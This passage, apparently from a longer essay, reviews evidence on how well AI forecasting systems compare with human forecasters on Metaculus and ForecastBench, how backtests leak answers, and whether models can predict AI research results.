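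Models can also write and resolve the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a FutureSearch system that drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other models checked the drafts for ambiguity and triviality, which left 1,499. A human expert re-checked 100 of the system's resolutions and found four errors. Each check took 13 minutes, so resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours. About 4 per cent of the questions had no valid answer, compared with about 8 per cent on Metaculus. A safety team could use such a system to write the questions about research decisions that Wentworth wanted, though none of the 12 topics in this set was AI.

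### From Autocast to present systems

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, an early test of machine forecasting that Steinhardt helped to create. It combines thousands of resolved questions from forecasting tournaments with a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could read only what people could have read at the time. The models of 2022 did far worse than the human crowd.

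Two years later, Steinhardt's group built a forecaster around a search system and described it in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It was still clearly less accurate than the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149.

Present systems work in much the same way, with stronger models and more thorough searches. Metaculus runs simple ones, called bots, to compare models. Each bot searches the news and passes a summary to a language model along with the question and its resolution rule. Metaculus instructs the model to note how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario that would lead to each outcome. The model is also told to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. It makes five forecasts, which the bot combines and submits.

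Commercial systems do more at each stage. One from the company Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Language models seem to forecast better when they reason for longer. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher for every model. The choice of search provider made no clear difference. Students and hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in that contest, so a small safety organisation could probably build its own.

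### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their records on the site. It picks the bots by their scores on separate questions, so that a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

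The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots give an event a 70 per cent chance, the Pros give it 80 per cent, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
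| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions. The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported there. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means a difference of less than 1 per cent.

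The summer interval is wider than the spring one and is consistent with a modest lead for either team, so the high p-value doesn't show that the teams are equal. Individual Pros also did better than individual bots in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. In the spring, Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while each bot worked alone in the last hour and a half. That advantage matters to someone choosing between the two services, but it makes the contest a poor test of whose judgement is better.

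Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08, because weak forecasters pull the median away from the strong forecasters' predictions.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which sets 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems, from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

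The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. Dominus (2026) counts 39 of them, who each forecast once, in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. The models have answered different questions since the superforecasters' round, so the institute has to adjust both scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

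Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. ForecastBench's leading entries now combine several models, which largely addresses this complaint.

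### Do the results hold for questions about AI?

Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute appears to have published a separate score for questions about AI. Metaculus includes such questions in its contests but breaks down results by type of answer, not by subject. There would probably be too few AI questions to compare anyway, with 99 questions spread over 17 categories.

Machines may be worse at forecasting AI progress than at forecasting other subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the best people and the best machines have both underestimated AI progress year after year. It cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust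 a little, and the instructions in Metaculus's bots encourage this. The method works badly when change is accelerating.

In February 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, AI systems had roughly matched the baseline. That month, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. A bot won it on 5 September.

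Alexander also reports the defence that AI abilities rise together, so the forecasters' many misses may amount to one mistake about the general pace, and even good forecasters make some mistakes. If so, the errors needn't continue. He asked experts at the institute whether telling a model to assume fast progress would fix the problem. They said the model raised its probabilities on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

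Safety researchers often want conditional forecasts, such as how much a policy would reduce some risk if a government adopted it. When the institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute has since started to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to predicting governments.

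### Leaked answers, copied prices and correlated bets

Testing a forecaster on future events is slow, so developers often use past events and try to hide the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how the answers leak. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in the 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues had similar giveaways, but these can't have mattered much, because the system still did worse than the crowd. In another set of questions, the share was at least 10 per cent.

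Search engines also leak answers in tests on past questions. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned its Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Some pages with old dates contain newer text. Models can also contain information about events after their stated training cutoff. Live contests such as those on Metaculus avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet, so their results deserve much more weight than results from tests on past questions.

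But they don't prevent copying. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own simple bots had a median score of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always forecasting 50 per cent would score 50.

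Copying market prices is a less convincing explanation for the best system's performance. Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions in August, and the superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6. These were the only two entries that came close to beating the market convincingly. Safety researchers still have reason to be wary of the weaker systems, because those systems do worst without a market price, and most safety researchers' questions will have no market.

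Correlated questions can also let a worse forecaster win. Suppose every question in a contest depends on whether AI progress speeds up next year, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Each event has an 80 per cent chance if it does and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes the speed-up and says 80 per cent. Her expected score is 0.16 if progress speeds up and 0.52 if it doesn't, so she does worse on average, at 0.34, but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If dozens of bots enter, the winner will probably be one that guessed correctly whether progress would speed up. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which for AI would mean including both years of slow progress and years of fast progress.

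### The case that machines have caught up

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He now thinks judgement matters less than he used to think, because people often rely on it when they have no time for research. A machine can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He admits that such systems, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes miss connections.

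Supporters also point to the summer Metaculus Cup, where bots came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But a single Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part. Halfway through the summer contest, only two of the ten best human forecasters from the spring were in the top ten again.

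Trading profits are better evidence against copying, because a trader who just agrees with the price makes no money. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. But much of that probably came from speed, because his system could check hundreds of markets for mistakes before anyone else corrected them. People also hear more about traders who won than about those who lost.

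A co-founder of Preseen predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting systems will come to dominate betting sites. If they do, market prices will largely be machine forecasts, which will make them much less useful as a human standard for judging machines.

Alexander concludes that the best bots and the best people are too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. That fits the evidence. FutureSearch gave a 1 per cent chance, and Preseen a 2.2 per cent chance, of a treaty between the United States and China that would slow AI and verify compliance in data centres. Alexander cared about this subject and didn't accept the forecasts, because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems had forecast well. He may be right, but a safety researcher who trusts machine forecasts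 only when she likes them gains nothing from them. She could avoid this by deciding which kinds of question she will trust them on before she sees the answers.

### Predicting research results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the results of experiments. A model was given two ideas for solving the same AI problem, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and had to pick the one that would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The ideas came from conference papers, with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. All the test papers appeared after the base model's cutoff date.

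| Test | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 77% correct | OpenAI's o3, without this training: about 50% |
| Pairs on language processing | 64.4% | Human experts: 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 63.6% | None |

The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers. The experts did no better than chance, which suggests that even specialists have little idea which of two plausible methods will work better. OpenAI's o3 also did no better than chance, even when given the same related papers, so training on earlier results seems to explain why the system did better, though newer models may need less of this training.

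The figure for unpublished ideas is the most relevant to a funder. In ten choices between pairs of methods, the system would pick the better one about six times, compared with five by chance. This small gain would be useful if each experiment takes months.

Models have also done well in other sciences. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results. The models identified the real version 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. This is easier than forecasting a study's result before anyone runs it, because people who knew the result wrote the rest of the abstract, which may contain hints.

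Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) came closer to real forecasting in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 can't have seen in training. A high correlation means that GPT-4 ranked the effects roughly correctly, but its estimates of their sizes could still be wrong.

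A funder could use such predictions to judge whether an idea is likely to work before anyone has spent money on it, which isn't possible with paper and citation counts. Geodesic, for example, could have asked a model about all nine of its proposals.

But a model trained on past papers may favour ideas that resemble earlier successes, and applicants could learn to write proposals that it rates highly. It also needs measurable results to learn from. A model can learn to predict whether one method of resisting jailbreaks beats another, because researchers can measure that. No benchmark shows whether infrabayesianism has made progress, so a funder would still have to ask someone like tailcalled about research of that kind.
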